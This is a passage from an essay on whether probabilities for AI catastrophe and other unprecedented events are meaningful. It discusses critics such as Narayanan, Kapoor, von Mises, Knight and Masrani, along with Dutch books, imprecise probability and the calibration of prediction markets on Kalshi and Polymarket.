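| No well-behaved AI stops them | 8% | 15% | 30% |
| **Chance of takeover** | **0.1%** | **0.9%** | **6.4%** |

The outer columns' figures for each step are all within a factor of two of the commenter's, yet the final answers in those columns differ by a factor of more than fifty. The commenter then lowered the estimate to perhaps 1 in 10,000, mainly because doomsday thinking and detailed long-range predictions have a bad reputation. That adjustment was not based on any calculation, and it changed the answer more than switching all five steps from one outer column to the other would.

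### Whether the estimates are too high

Errors this large could go in either direction, but Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most are overestimates. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. People who work on AI safety may show commitment by giving a high "p(doom)", or probability of an AI disaster. The forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction, so people who take up forecasting may already be unusually worried about it.

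Selection doesn't prove that the estimates are wrong. People presumably become volcanologists because they think volcanoes matter, and we still trust them about volcanoes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that evidence corrects mistakes in other fields. If election forecasters always favoured incumbents, everyone would notice after a few elections. They think so little evidence bears on AI extinction that people mostly keep the views they arrived with. The XPT's organisers did report that few participants changed their minds, even though they had cash incentives to persuade each other.

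titotal describes how a weak guess can become a consensus. A well-known thinker puts the risk from some new threat at 5% in a report. Others read it and give similar numbers, and soon 5% is the moderate position. Had the first guess been 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead.

Trying to be humble can also inflate a probability estimate. titotal imagines Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. Ed gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because being 99% sure it won't erupt seems arrogant. His estimate is about 700 times the scientific one, which is about 1 in 14,000.

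Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about scoring is less convincing. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to someone who says 0% for an event that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster has reason to report the higher end of her range. Suppose she finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% equally plausible. She gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.37%, which is higher than the middle value but is also the right answer. If red balls made up 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of the balls in three urns, and someone drew a ball from an urn picked at random, the chance of drawing a red one would be 0.37%. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that forecasters may ignore scores that won't arrive for decades.

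Other biases push estimates down. titotal mentions normalcy bias, the tendency to expect the future to resemble the present, and the ostrich effect, the tendency to avoid distressing information. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that they find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive and consider them out of scope. They think campaigners who use high estimates to justify policies that restrict freedom should have to defend those estimates. This may be a reasonable rule about who has to justify a policy, but it can't show that the estimates are too high, because that would require weighing the biases in both directions.

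### Hickman's reply and the invasion of Ukraine

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied that many serious risks lack a clear reference class. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war. The nuclear policy expert James Acton compared forecasting their use today to predicting the 2024 US election using only the results of elections held before the system changed in 1804. He still thought forecasting was worth trying. A commenter on the 2024 essay similarly argued that if many national security experts saw a 5% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons within a year, policymakers would be foolish to dismiss that estimate as unscientific.

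Hickman's main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 11 December 2021 Metaculus opened a question about whether Russia would invade before 2023. By 15 December the community forecast was 34%, while Foreign Policy published an article saying that Moscow probably wouldn't attack. The forecast was 45% on 28 January, when President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". On 9 February Al Jazeera ran a piece whose headline said that Russia would not invade. Two days later the forecast jumped to 70%, and the invasion began on 24 February.

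These numbers were clearly more useful than the headlines because readers could see from them how likely an invasion was and how quickly the danger was growing. They are weaker evidence of accuracy, partly because they cover only one question. The December forecast earned a Brier score of 0.44, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, while the forecast of 70% earned 0.09.

The Ukraine example does little to answer the objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that track records are valuable in geopolitics. Russia had seized Crimea in 2014, troops were visibly gathering near the border, and the question would resolve within about a year. For AI, the question is whether a catastrophe would also follow a visible build-up that forecasters would know how to interpret. Hickman expects useful signs, such as AI systems passing new benchmarks, new laws, or events in Taiwan, where factories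 make many of the world's advanced chips. But nobody has seen which signs come before an AI catastrophe, whereas forecasters knew what troops on a border usually mean.

The nuclear comparison is more of a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because nobody can check nuclear forecasts against many outcomes either. They could fairly reply that nuclear weapons exist and their effects are well known, so forecasters mainly have to predict human decisions, but this too is a difference of degree.

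Hickman also thinks numbers help people reason together. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives that attack a 1% chance. But these figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today. The error supports her case for the modest claim, since nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

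She adds that anyone who calls the risk "negligible" is making a forecast too. That criticism is a little unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor wrote only that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. But they also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and Hickman reasonably asks by how much. Another commenter pointed out that if nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

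The two sides are closer on forecasts of AI progress. Hickman wants to place less trust in people who are repeatedly surprised by it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that success in forecasting AI milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting later ones, but they doubt that it is much evidence of skill at forecasting AI's consequences. In a September 2025 guide to their views in AI as Normal Technology, they cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 forecast what AI would be like by 2026. They call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say that his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

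### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, repeats that probabilities of AI risk "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". It calls a risk speculative if we don't know whether the true risk is zero and more research could settle the question. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The essay doesn't class nuclear war as speculative, because the uncertainty comes mostly from how events will unfold. It does class catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions, as speculative.

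AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to classing some risks as speculative and then giving them low priority. The asteroid example supports this objection, because a 2% chance of impact was a good reason to keep measuring even though the asteroid would either hit or miss. However, the astronomers could use a theory of orbits to work out how far off their measurements might be, and nobody has an equivalent for misaligned AI.

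Narayanan and Kapoor have since worked more on other ways of handling the uncertainty. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they accepted that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks. They argued for resilience, or improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and said that restrictions based on anticipated harms need a stronger justification than those based on harms already seen.

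By November 2026 they were also taking more interest in warning signs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, which many forecasts of explosive progress assume. They plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Repeated tests could give forecasters some of the evidence that the 2024 essay found missing, although they would reveal more about what AI can do than about whether people can control it.

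## The case that unprecedented events should not get a single number

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the evidence behind estimates of AI catastrophe, so better evidence could satisfy them. Other critics think some events have no probability, or no single one, however skilled the forecaster is. If they are right, the modest claim is false or has to be weakened.

### Probability as a property of a series

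The strictest version of this view comes from the mathematician Richard von Mises, in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a 1940 lecture. He defined probability only for an endless sequence of observations, which he called a kollektiv. For example, a list of healthy 40-year-old men could record 1 for each man who reaches 41 and 0 for each who dies first. As the list grows, the share of 1s settles towards some value, which is the probability of surviving the year. The list must also be random, so that selecting entries by a rule based only on earlier entries doesn't change that value. A gambler who bets only after three losses, for example, should win no more often than one who bets every time. No real list is endless, but von Mises pointed out that geometry also uses infinite straight lines, although real lines are finite.

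On this definition, the probability belongs to the list, not to any man on it. The philosopher C. D. Broad (1937) considered a Mr Smith who had just turned 40. Von Mises thought it meaningless to ask for Smith's chance of reaching 41, and argued that Smith is an Englishman, a European and a human being, and that each of these classes has a different death rate. Broad replied that this argument bears on a different point. That seems right, since any doubt an insurer has about which death rate to use for Smith doesn't make the question meaningless, and she has to quote him a premium anyway.

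Von Mises also refused to apply the mathematics of probability to the question of whether Napoleon was a historical person or a solar myth. He would have to refuse for an AI catastrophe this century too, since it belongs to no sequence of repeated observations. But he accepted people calling such things probable in conversation, just as a physicist accepts loose everyday talk about energy. His view therefore undermines the modest claim only if the mathematics applies solely to sequences, and by 1940 two other writers had given good reasons to think that it also applies to beliefs.

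### What Knight and Keynes thought nobody could calculate

The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. They can calculate some, such as the chance of a six with a perfect die. They find others by counting past cases, as insurers do when they count how many buildings burn. A manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging his factory can do neither, because his situation differs too much from earlier ones. He has to rely on an estimate, for which Knight saw "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty.

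Knight knew that the manufacturer would still judge how likely his plan was to succeed, and how far to trust that judgement. He thought it misleading to treat the result as an objective probability, even though it is a fraction. He also accepted that nothing is absolutely unique, and that cases lie on a gradual scale from house fires to the factory. His view is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than to von Mises's, because better comparisons could move a case along that scale.

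John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, described a similar scale. Roulette isn't uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. His examples of the most uncertain things were a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, and how soon a new invention would become obsolete. He saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability of these: "We simply do not know." Keynes still thought some opinions about them were better than others. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, explains that he thought people could find grounds for belief by combining several lines of argument and considering how much weight they carried.

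Keynes added that people have to act, so they behave as if they had multiplied each possible outcome by its probability. The economist Milton Friedman used similar behaviour to reject Knight's distinction, saying in a passage that Mises Wire reproduces that we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Keynes could have agreed with that statement. A government may spend on AI safety as if it put the risk at 1%, but that doesn't mean anyone there has a good reason for choosing 1%.

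### The objection from Popper's followers

The philosopher Karl Popper held that knowledge grows when people propose theories and try to refute them. Some of his followers distrust degrees of belief altogether, including Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher who debated the subject on the podcast Doom Debates in 2024. Masrani uses Bayesian statistics in his own research and accepts probabilities that come from data or simulations. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, part of an exchange of public letters, he explains why he objects to numbers that express only how confident somebody feels.

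Masrani's main example comes from *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord starts from the experts' overall view that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines another expert replying that the chance is only 0.00001%, and a heckler shouting that it is over a thousand times greater than one half. Nobody learns anything from the exchange, because anyone could defend any number this way.

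Masrani is right that a number isn't an argument. But people who offer a number usually have arguments as well, and giving the number lets others know how strong they think those arguments are.

Masrani also thinks nobody can forecast events that depend on knowledge people don't yet have. If we could say today what scientists will discover in 2050, we would already have discovered it. Thomas Malthus predicted mass starvation without knowing how farming would improve, and Masrani thinks forecasts of superintelligent AI have the same flaw. He accepts forecasts of volcanic eruptions and the return of Halley's comet, which will presumably happen whatever we learn.

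This is a good argument against anyone who claims to know what a future discovery will be, but a much weaker one against someone who only estimates how likely a discovery is. Kokotajlo's successful predictions about AI technology, for example, depended on research that nobody had done yet. The argument has more force for catastrophe, which depends partly on whether people learn to control powerful AI, but there it counts equally against estimates of 0.01% and 50%.

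Masrani still thinks people should act on the danger, because the option of doing nothing hasn't survived criticism. He thinks people should make decisions by inventing options, criticising them, and choosing whichever holds up best. When a friend asked him whether to quit a job, he suggested going part-time or taking leave, which the friend would never have found by comparing quitting with staying. This is good advice, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to spend. If plans against two dangers both survive criticism and there is money for only one, somebody will have to ask which danger is more likely.

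### Bets and beliefs

The classic reply to all these critics came from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in a paper he wrote in 1926, and independently from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Both measured degrees of belief by the bets people would accept, which works even for an event that never repeats.

Alexander has used an informal version of this argument. In his example, NASA tells the president that an alien craft will land within a day. The president has no model of such visits, but he will probably put the military on alert and do nothing about banana plantations. This suggests he thinks the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. Masrani replies that the president only has to think of options and criticise them. Both could be right, because Ramsey's argument is about what a choice commits someone to, however they reached it.

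A single choice reveals little about the president's probability, though. Suppose the alert costs $1 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if an attack came. If he cares only about the money, ordering the alert shows only that he puts the chance of an attack above 0.1%. To learn his exact number, someone would have to offer him many bets at different prices and require him to take one side of each.

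Someone who does take one side of every bet has to keep his probabilities consistent. Suppose Dan will buy or sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, at prices matching his probabilities. He gives 10% to people first landing on Mars before 2040, 15% to a first landing in the 2040s, and 40% to a landing before 2050. A bookmaker sells Dan the 2050 contract for 40 cents and buys the other two from him for 10 and 15 cents, so Dan has spent 15 cents more than he has received. He can't recover it, because if people land before 2050, he collects $1 on the contract he bought and owes $1 on one of the two he sold, and if they don't, none of the contracts pays.

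| First landing on Mars | Dan collects | Dan pays out | Dan's final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | $1 | $1 | −15 cents |
| In the 2040s | $1 | $1 | −15 cents |
| Not before 2050 | $0 | $0 | −15 cents |

The bookmaker makes this profit, known as a Dutch book, without knowing anything about Mars. Dan can protect himself by lowering his 40% to 25%, the sum of the other two. By his own probabilities, each bet then has an expected gain of zero, and so does any combination of them. A combination that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected gain, so the bookmaker can't construct one.

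But Dan would be just as safe with 0.004%, 0.006% and 0.01%, or with 20%, 30% and 50%. Both 0.01% and 50% can be coherent probabilities for a Mars landing or an AI catastrophe, so coherence can't show that either estimate is accurate. In Masrani's imaginary quarrel, coherence would rule out only the heckler's probability, which comes to more than 50,000%.

A commenter on *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, an online dialogue between a frequentist and a more Bayesian partner, mentions a related result by the statistician Abraham Wald. A method is admissible if no other method does at least as well in every situation and better in some. Wald showed that, with some technical exceptions, every admissible method matches what someone would do if they started with certain probabilities and updated them on the evidence. This is another good reason to think in probabilities, but it doesn't tell us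 which probabilities to start with.

De Finetti wrote that "probability does not exist", meaning that probabilities are people's degrees of belief, not properties of the world like mass or temperature. He would therefore have agreed with Masrani that a single event has no objective probability, but calibration does not require one.

Masrani rejects Dutch book arguments because they apply to ideally rational agents, and humans aren't rational. This reply seems weak, because even an imperfectly rational Dan has a reason to change his numbers once he sees that he will lose 15 cents whatever happens. A better reply is that Dan can refuse to bet. The bookmaker could trap him only because he was willing to buy and sell at the same price, and someone who knows little about space travel might sensibly decline to do that.

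### A range instead of a number

Some philosophers therefore recommend a middle view, called imprecise probability. A person represents her belief with a set of probabilities, often a range such as 1% to 20%. With that range, she would pay up to 1 cent for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, and she would sell one for 20 cents or more. At prices in between, she neither buys nor sells. She is safe from Dutch books as long as at least one coherent set of probabilities fits inside all her ranges, because none of the bets she accepts has an expected loss under those probabilities.

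A range can't always be reduced to an average. The forecaster who found 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% equally plausible could average them to get 0.37%, but only because "equally plausible" gives each a weight of one third. Someone with no grounds for any particular weights can't calculate an average. On the middle view, she should keep the whole range from 0.01% to 1%, without treating the middle as more likely than the ends.

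Defenders of ranges consider them more honest than a single number, which can hide how little someone knows. Knight describes two men betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. One knows that the urn holds three red balls for every black one, so he can say 75% for red. The other knows only that it holds both colours. If he has to bet, he must treat red and black as equally likely, which gives the same 50% as a fair coin. Alexander would let him say 50% and explain, if anyone asks, how little evidence he has. Defenders of ranges would have him say that the chance lies anywhere between 0% and 100%, so that the answer itself shows how little he knows.

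A range also helps when the probability of destruction depends on how someone divides the future into possibilities, because the range can include the probability from each division. The frequentist in *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* similarly worries that when there are very many possibilities, any single distribution brings in assumptions you may never have intended.

The main objection is that a very wide range may never narrow. When evidence arrives, the usual rule is to update every probability in the set. Suppose researchers make a series of independent findings, each ten times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. Each finding multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. The table shows what happens to two people's ranges.

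| Findings so far | Wide range | Narrower range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% to 50% | 1% to 20% |
| One | 0.1% to 91% | 9% to 71% |
| Two | 1% to 99% | 50% to 96% |
| Three | 9% to 99.9% | 91% to 99.6% |
| Four | 50% to 99.99% | 99% to 99.96% |

After two strong findings, the first person's range is 1% to 99%, which is wider than the one she started with. More findings would eventually narrow it. But someone who starts with every probability between 0% and 100% will never narrow their range. Any probability they might hold after the first finding, such as 50%, comes from some starting probability, in this case about 9%, that was already in their range. Their range is therefore the same after a thousand findings as after none, even though it was supposed to describe someone who could learn.

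Von Mises noticed something similar about single starting probabilities. Two people who start with very different probabilities end up close together after many observations, but with little evidence their answers depend heavily on where they started. AI catastrophe has no past cases, so the starting point matters a great deal, whether it is a number or a range.

Defenders of ranges can reply that nobody is completely ignorant about AI, so the range should leave out the extremes. But someone then has to decide whether it begins at 1% or at 0.01%, which takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a single number. A range can still better describe the beliefs of a person who is sure that 0.0001% is too low and 90% too high, and has no firm opinion in between. However, she has no obvious way to decide on a policy that would be worthwhile at one end of her range and wasteful at the other, and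 philosophers disagree about what she should do.

### What a forecasting record is a record of

The success of prediction markets and forecasting tournaments is evidence that probabilities for single events can be useful. Keynes put a European war among the things nobody could calculate, yet good forecasters have repeatedly told likely geopolitical events from unlikely ones several months ahead. Their record shows that their probabilities contain information, even though they have no formula of the kind Keynes had in mind. But success over several months has little bearing on his example of the copper price in twenty years' time.

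A frequentist can accept these results and still define probability as frequency. Suppose that Samotsvety gives a 17% chance to 1,000 events and 170 of them happen. The frequentist can say that 17% describes how often such forecasts come true as a series, and that the impeachment of a particular president still has no probability. Knight anticipated this in 1921 when he observed that people often judge how far to trust a man by grouping his decisions in all sorts of situations, instead of grouping similar situations.

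*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* applies this reading to Alexander's predictions for 2019. Of the 37 predictions he made with 80% confidence, 31 were right, as were 16 of the 17 he made with 90% confidence. Masrani says that these results are evidence about Alexander, not about the future. We could have learned the same thing sooner by asking Alexander a few hundred pub quiz questions.

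The comparison with a quiz goes too far, because quiz answers can already be found in a book, while nobody could look up the events of 2019 in advance. A forecaster who consistently gives higher probabilities to the events that happen must have had some information about them. This ability, called discrimination, depends on the world as well as on the forecaster. Masrani's point holds better for calibration, which Anna achieved just by repeating the base rate.

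The frequentist reading also leaves unclear which series a forecast belongs to. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 forecasts concern politics, and 144 of those events happen, while the other 100 concern technology, and 26 happen. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall, but a forecast of 17% comes true 16% of the time in politics and 26% in technology. Von Mises accepted that one fact can belong to several sequences and have a different probability in each. Knight, too, thought that people trust a man's judgement within a more or less definite field. A 17% forecast of AI catastrophe belongs to the whole series and also to a much smaller series of forecasts about unprecedented disasters, none of which has been scored.

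The frequentist in *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* is less strict than von Mises. He accepts methods that produce probabilities for single events and judges them by how well they perform over many questions, using measures such as the Brier score. He still insists that each event either happens or doesn't. Someone making a decision would hardly notice the difference between this view and the modest claim, and could call the number a "shmrobability", as Alexander suggests.

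Friedman and colleagues found that rounding made tournament forecasts less accurate, so someone who answered every foreign policy question with "between 10% and 90%" would discard information that good forecasters have. But the tournament questions closed within months, and success on them is no reason to think that anyone can justify a narrow range for AI catastrophe.

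## What the record of prediction markets shows

Prediction markets offer a much larger test than the forecasting tournaments. Friedman and colleagues studied 380 questions, whereas Le compares prices with outcomes for 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, using 353 million trades. The prices carry a lot of information, but their calibration varies with the subject, the horizon and the price, so good calibration on football or inflation may not extend to a new kind of question. The evidence is thinnest for unlikely and distant events.

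### What people trade

There are many contracts, but most cover only a few subjects. Sport and cryptocurrency prices account for 63% of the Kalshi contracts in Le's data, and politics for only 3%. Trading volume is even more concentrated. According to Asterisk, sport makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, and sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections together make up over 80% of Polymarket's.

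The Asterisk analysis searched about 194,000 markets for any that might help someone make a decision, and kept 6,797. The largest group, with 2,821 markets, tracks risks such as military strikes and bank failures. Its author, who runs an AI forecasting company, thinks these markets are good for following a known danger but not for detecting a new one, because a story has to be big before it attracts enough traders.

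The few AI markets don't help much either. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best model rely on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, which the author doesn't consider a credible measure. Even if these prices were perfectly calibrated, they would only forecast the popularity of chatbots over the next few days, which has little to do with whether people will lose control of AI.

Kalshi's early pandemic markets may be the closest thing in the record to a new danger spreading quickly. In 2021 the exchange listed weekly contracts on Covid cases and vaccinations, with only about $8,000 of trading in each. A contract that German cases would be above 35,000 for the week ending 28 December traded at 3 cents a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it paid out. As a forecast, 3% had a Brier score of 0.94, close to the worst possible. One miss doesn't show that the price was wrong. But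 the author counts several big misses among these markets, and traders who had followed Covid for over a year still gave little weight to a development like Omicron.

### How prices compare with outcomes

Le summarises calibration with a number called the recalibration slope, which is easiest to understand through odds. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3. If the slope is 1, those odds are right. If the slope is 2, the true odds are the square of the odds in the price, or 49 to 9, so 70-cent contracts pay 84% of the time and 30-cent contracts pay 16% of the time. A slope above 1 therefore means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. (The full method also allows for Yes contracts paying more or less often than their prices imply across the board. The illustrations here leave that out.)

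On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed, which is almost perfect. More than a month before closing it was 1.32. At that slope, a 70-cent contract pays about 75% of the time and a 10-cent contract about 5% of the time. The averages conceal large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Last hour | 1–2 days | 2 days–1 week | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
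| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sport | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Political prices are too close to 50% at every horizon in the table. Across all horizons, Le estimates that contracts trading at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics, 78% in sport and 69% in weather. So the same price can correspond to different probabilities depending on the subject. Le suggests that partisans on both sides keep political prices near 50%, and that weather traders overreact to the latest forecast, but the data can't confirm either explanation.

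The result for politics also holds on Polymarket, where the average slope was 1.45, compared with 1.06 for both sport and cryptocurrency. It is less certain that prices get worse at longer horizons. Polymarket's political slope was 2.08 between two days and a week before closing, but only 1.08 more than a month before. Many contracts also last only a few hours or days, so long-horizon and short-horizon prices come from different mixes of contracts. Le therefore followed 2,859 Kalshi contracts that people traded at every stage. Their slopes were higher more than a month before closing than in the final day, at 1.63 compared with 1.34 for politics and 1.37 compared with 0.89 for sport. This makes it more likely that horizon has a real effect on Kalshi prices. Still, related contracts tend to win or lose together, and once Le allowed for this, roughly half of the variation in Kalshi's slopes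 looked like noise.

People can correct an error that recurs. Someone who sees a political contract at 70 cents a few days before it closes can apply the slope of 1.83 and read the price as 83%. But that correction comes from earlier political contracts at the same horizon, and AI catastrophe has no earlier contracts. Le also left out one subject and predicted its slopes from those of the other subjects, and the predictions were poor. This fairly direct test suggests that calibration on familiar subjects doesn't show how to read prices on an unfamiliar one.

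The study also has two gaps that matter for AI catastrophe. Le excluded every trade below 5 cents or above 95 cents, because at those prices a change of one cent moves the odds too much. The main results therefore don't cover estimates such as 1% or 0.05%. Le repeated the analysis with prices from 1 to 99 cents and found similar differences between subjects, but a single slope for the whole range doesn't show how accurate the cheapest contracts were. Kalshi's minimum price is also 1 cent, so its prices can't distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million.

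The other gap is at long horizons. The longest category, "more than a month", groups contracts with five weeks left with those that have several years left. Kalshi's trades in the data run from July 2021 to December 2025, so no resolved contract can have traded more than four and a half years before resolving, while many forecasts of AI catastrophe extend to 2100.

### What happens to people who buy cheap contracts

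Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) did include the cheapest contracts. They collected daily prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts, from ten days before closing up to closing. About a third of these prices were 10 cents or less, counting both the Yes and the No side of each trade. People who bought at 10 cents or less and held their contracts until they settled lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. People who bought at more than 50 cents made small gains. Economists call this pattern the favourite–longshot bias. Bettors pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, as they have at racetracks for decades.

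A buyer who accepted an offer of 5 cents for a Kalshi contract also paid a fee of about a third of a cent, so she spent 5.33 cents in total. If she lost 60% of that on average, she got back 2.13 cents, so the contract must have paid out about 2.1% of the time. She needed it to pay out 5.3% of the time to break even.

This figure is rough, because the 60% is an average over every price from 1 to 10 cents. If the cheapest contracts did worst, the 5-cent ones must have done better than that average. Bürgi and colleagues also fitted a straight line to all their Yes prices, and it implies that 5-cent contracts paid about 3.4% of the time. So someone who read 5 cents as a 5% chance overestimated the probability by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.4. The error is small in percentage points, and a journalist reporting on an election could safely ignore it. It matters more to someone deciding how much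 to spend on preventing a disaster, because halving the probability halves the expected benefit.

Bürgi and colleagues explain the losses with a model in which traders slightly overestimate small chances. In the version they present, the average belief lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%. This barely changes a true chance of 40%, which becomes 40.9%, but it raises a true chance of 1% to 5.4%. If people who forecast AI catastrophe had the same bias, their estimates could be several times too high, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect. Whether they have it is very uncertain, though. The economists chose the 9% to fit average returns in ten-cent price bands, so it may not hold for chances far below 1%, and people who buy cheap contracts for fun may not think like people who study AI.

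The bias looks much weaker on Polymarket. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used data on 588 million trades there. When they gave every contract equal weight, purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3%. The loss per dollar spent was 19.3%, but that estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be a small gain. When they instead grouped related contracts, such as those on the different candidates in one election, and gave each group equal weight, the same purchases gained 4.1%. Groups with many contracts had worse returns on cheap purchases, and this method gives those groups less weight.

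Buyers can lose money even when events happen more often than the prices imply. With every contract weighted equally, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that cheap purchases lost money even though they paid out about a quarter of a percentage point more often than their prices implied. To see how this can happen, suppose that half the contracts cost 1 cent and never pay, while the other half cost 9 cents and pay 11% of the time. The first kind pays one percentage point less often than its price implies and the second two points more often, so on average the prices are half a point too low. But a buyer loses 100% on the first kind and gains 22% on the second, for an average loss of 39%. The return depends on the size of each error relative to the price, so the very cheapest contracts have a large effect on it.

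The results also differ by subject. On Polymarket, cheap political contracts lost money under both of the main calculations, but cheap sports contracts didn't lose money under either. On Kalshi, Le finds the largest errors in politics, whereas Bürgi and colleagues found a weaker favourite–longshot pattern in politics than in most other subjects, and couldn't distinguish it from zero. The two studies cover different horizons, and Le's slopes give more weight to heavily traded contracts, so the findings don't necessarily contradict each other. But they imply different adjustments to the price of a cheap political contract.

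More trading doesn't reliably solve the problem. Bürgi and colleagues found the strongest bias in the least-traded fifth of contracts, but the bias didn't shrink steadily as trading increased beyond that level. On Polymarket, buyers of cheap contracts lost the most per dollar in the markets with the heaviest earlier trading. In Asterisk's sample, busier markets were more accurate only among those lasting 90 days or more, which made up about a quarter of the sample.

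There is also some evidence that traders give unlikely events too little weight. In *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, Angelini (2026) studied Kalshi's contracts on whether monthly American inflation would exceed thresholds such as 0.2% or 0.3%. Angelini sorted the monthly figures into thirds by the market's probability of inflation above 0.4%. In the lowest third, the average probability a week ahead was 0%, yet inflation exceeded 0.4% in 20% of cases. A day ahead, the average probability was still 0%, and inflation exceeded 0.4% in 16% of cases.

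The group has 25 cases, so the 20% is five surprises. Some may not be independent, because the sample includes two measures of inflation that often move together. And since Kalshi's lowest price is 1 cent, the 0% must come at least partly from the way Angelini reconstructed the probabilities. We therefore can't safely conclude that Kalshi's traders generally neglect unlikely inflation figures. But the result is evidence against a simple rule of lowering every small market probability. Applying that rule to AI catastrophe would mean guessing that it resembles a cheap Kalshi contract rather than an inflation surprise.

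### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing much, as Anna was by repeating the base rate. In Le's data, 38.1% of the resolved Kalshi contracts resolved Yes, so she could have said 38.1% every time. Her Brier score would have been 0.381 × 0.619² + 0.619 × 0.381², or about 0.236, slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. She would also have said 38.1% for a contract on AI catastrophe, had Kalshi listed one, and her record would have looked just as good.

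Real prices do much better than this. A Brier score equals the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate, minus a reward for discrimination, plus a penalty for poor calibration. For political contracts on Kalshi, Le's figures give 0.242 − 0.147 + 0.024 = 0.119. The table compares the subjects, giving more weight to contracts that people traded more.

| Subject | Average calibration error | Brier score of prices | Brier score of a constant forecaster |
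|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 11.7 points | 0.119 | 0.242 |
| Finance | 1.6 points | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Entertainment | 2.2 points | 0.160 | 0.246 |
| Weather | 1.6 points | 0.172 | 0.229 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.7 points | 0.174 | 0.247 |
| Sport | 0.8 points | 0.185 | 0.248 |

Politics has by far the worst calibration but the best Brier score. Political traders were good at telling which events would happen, but their prices weren't extreme enough. Sports prices were almost perfectly calibrated but distinguished winners from losers much less well, probably because many matches are close to even. The political score may overstate the market's accuracy somewhat, since a few heavily traded events, such as the 2024 election, presumably affect it heavily. Still, the gap between Brier scores of 0.119 and 0.242 is large, and it supports the modest claim better than calibration alone would.

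Two mathematical results show why calibration alone is weak evidence of knowledge. The first is from the statistician Philip Dawid. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) considers someone who forecasts a series of events, learns each outcome before making the next forecast, and keeps her probabilities consistent throughout. Dawid proved that she must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run.

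For example, suppose Nina believes that every day has a 30% chance of rain, whatever happened on earlier days, and Omar believes that every day has a 70% chance. Nina is certain that it will rain on 30% of days in the long run, so she is certain that her forecasts will be calibrated. Omar is just as certain about his, but at most one of them can be right. Dawid's theorem gives the same conclusion for people who learn from the weather as they go. Any consistent forecaster is confident in her own calibration, so her confidence gives other people no reason to trust her, and they have to check her forecasts against the outcomes.

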